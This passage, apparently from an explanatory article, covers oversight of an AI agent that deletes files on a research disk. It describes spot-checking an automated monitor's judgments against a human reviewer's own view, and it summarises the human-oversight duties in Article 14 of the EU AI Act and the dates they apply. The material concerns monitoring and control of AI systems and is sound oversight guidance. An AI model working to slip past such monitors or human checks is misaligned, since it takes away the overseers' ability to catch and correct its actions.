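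They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. The engineer could do this with ten randomly chosen deletions a month. When she and the monitor disagree, she can investigate which of them is out of date and add the case to her tests.

### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the human overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

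- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop

An automated monitor can help with these tasks, but it can't replace the human overseer because the duty refers to "natural persons".

These rules don't apply yet. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must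 comply by 2 August 2030.

An agent that tidies a research team's disk would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't require the engineer's company to keep a person overseeing it.
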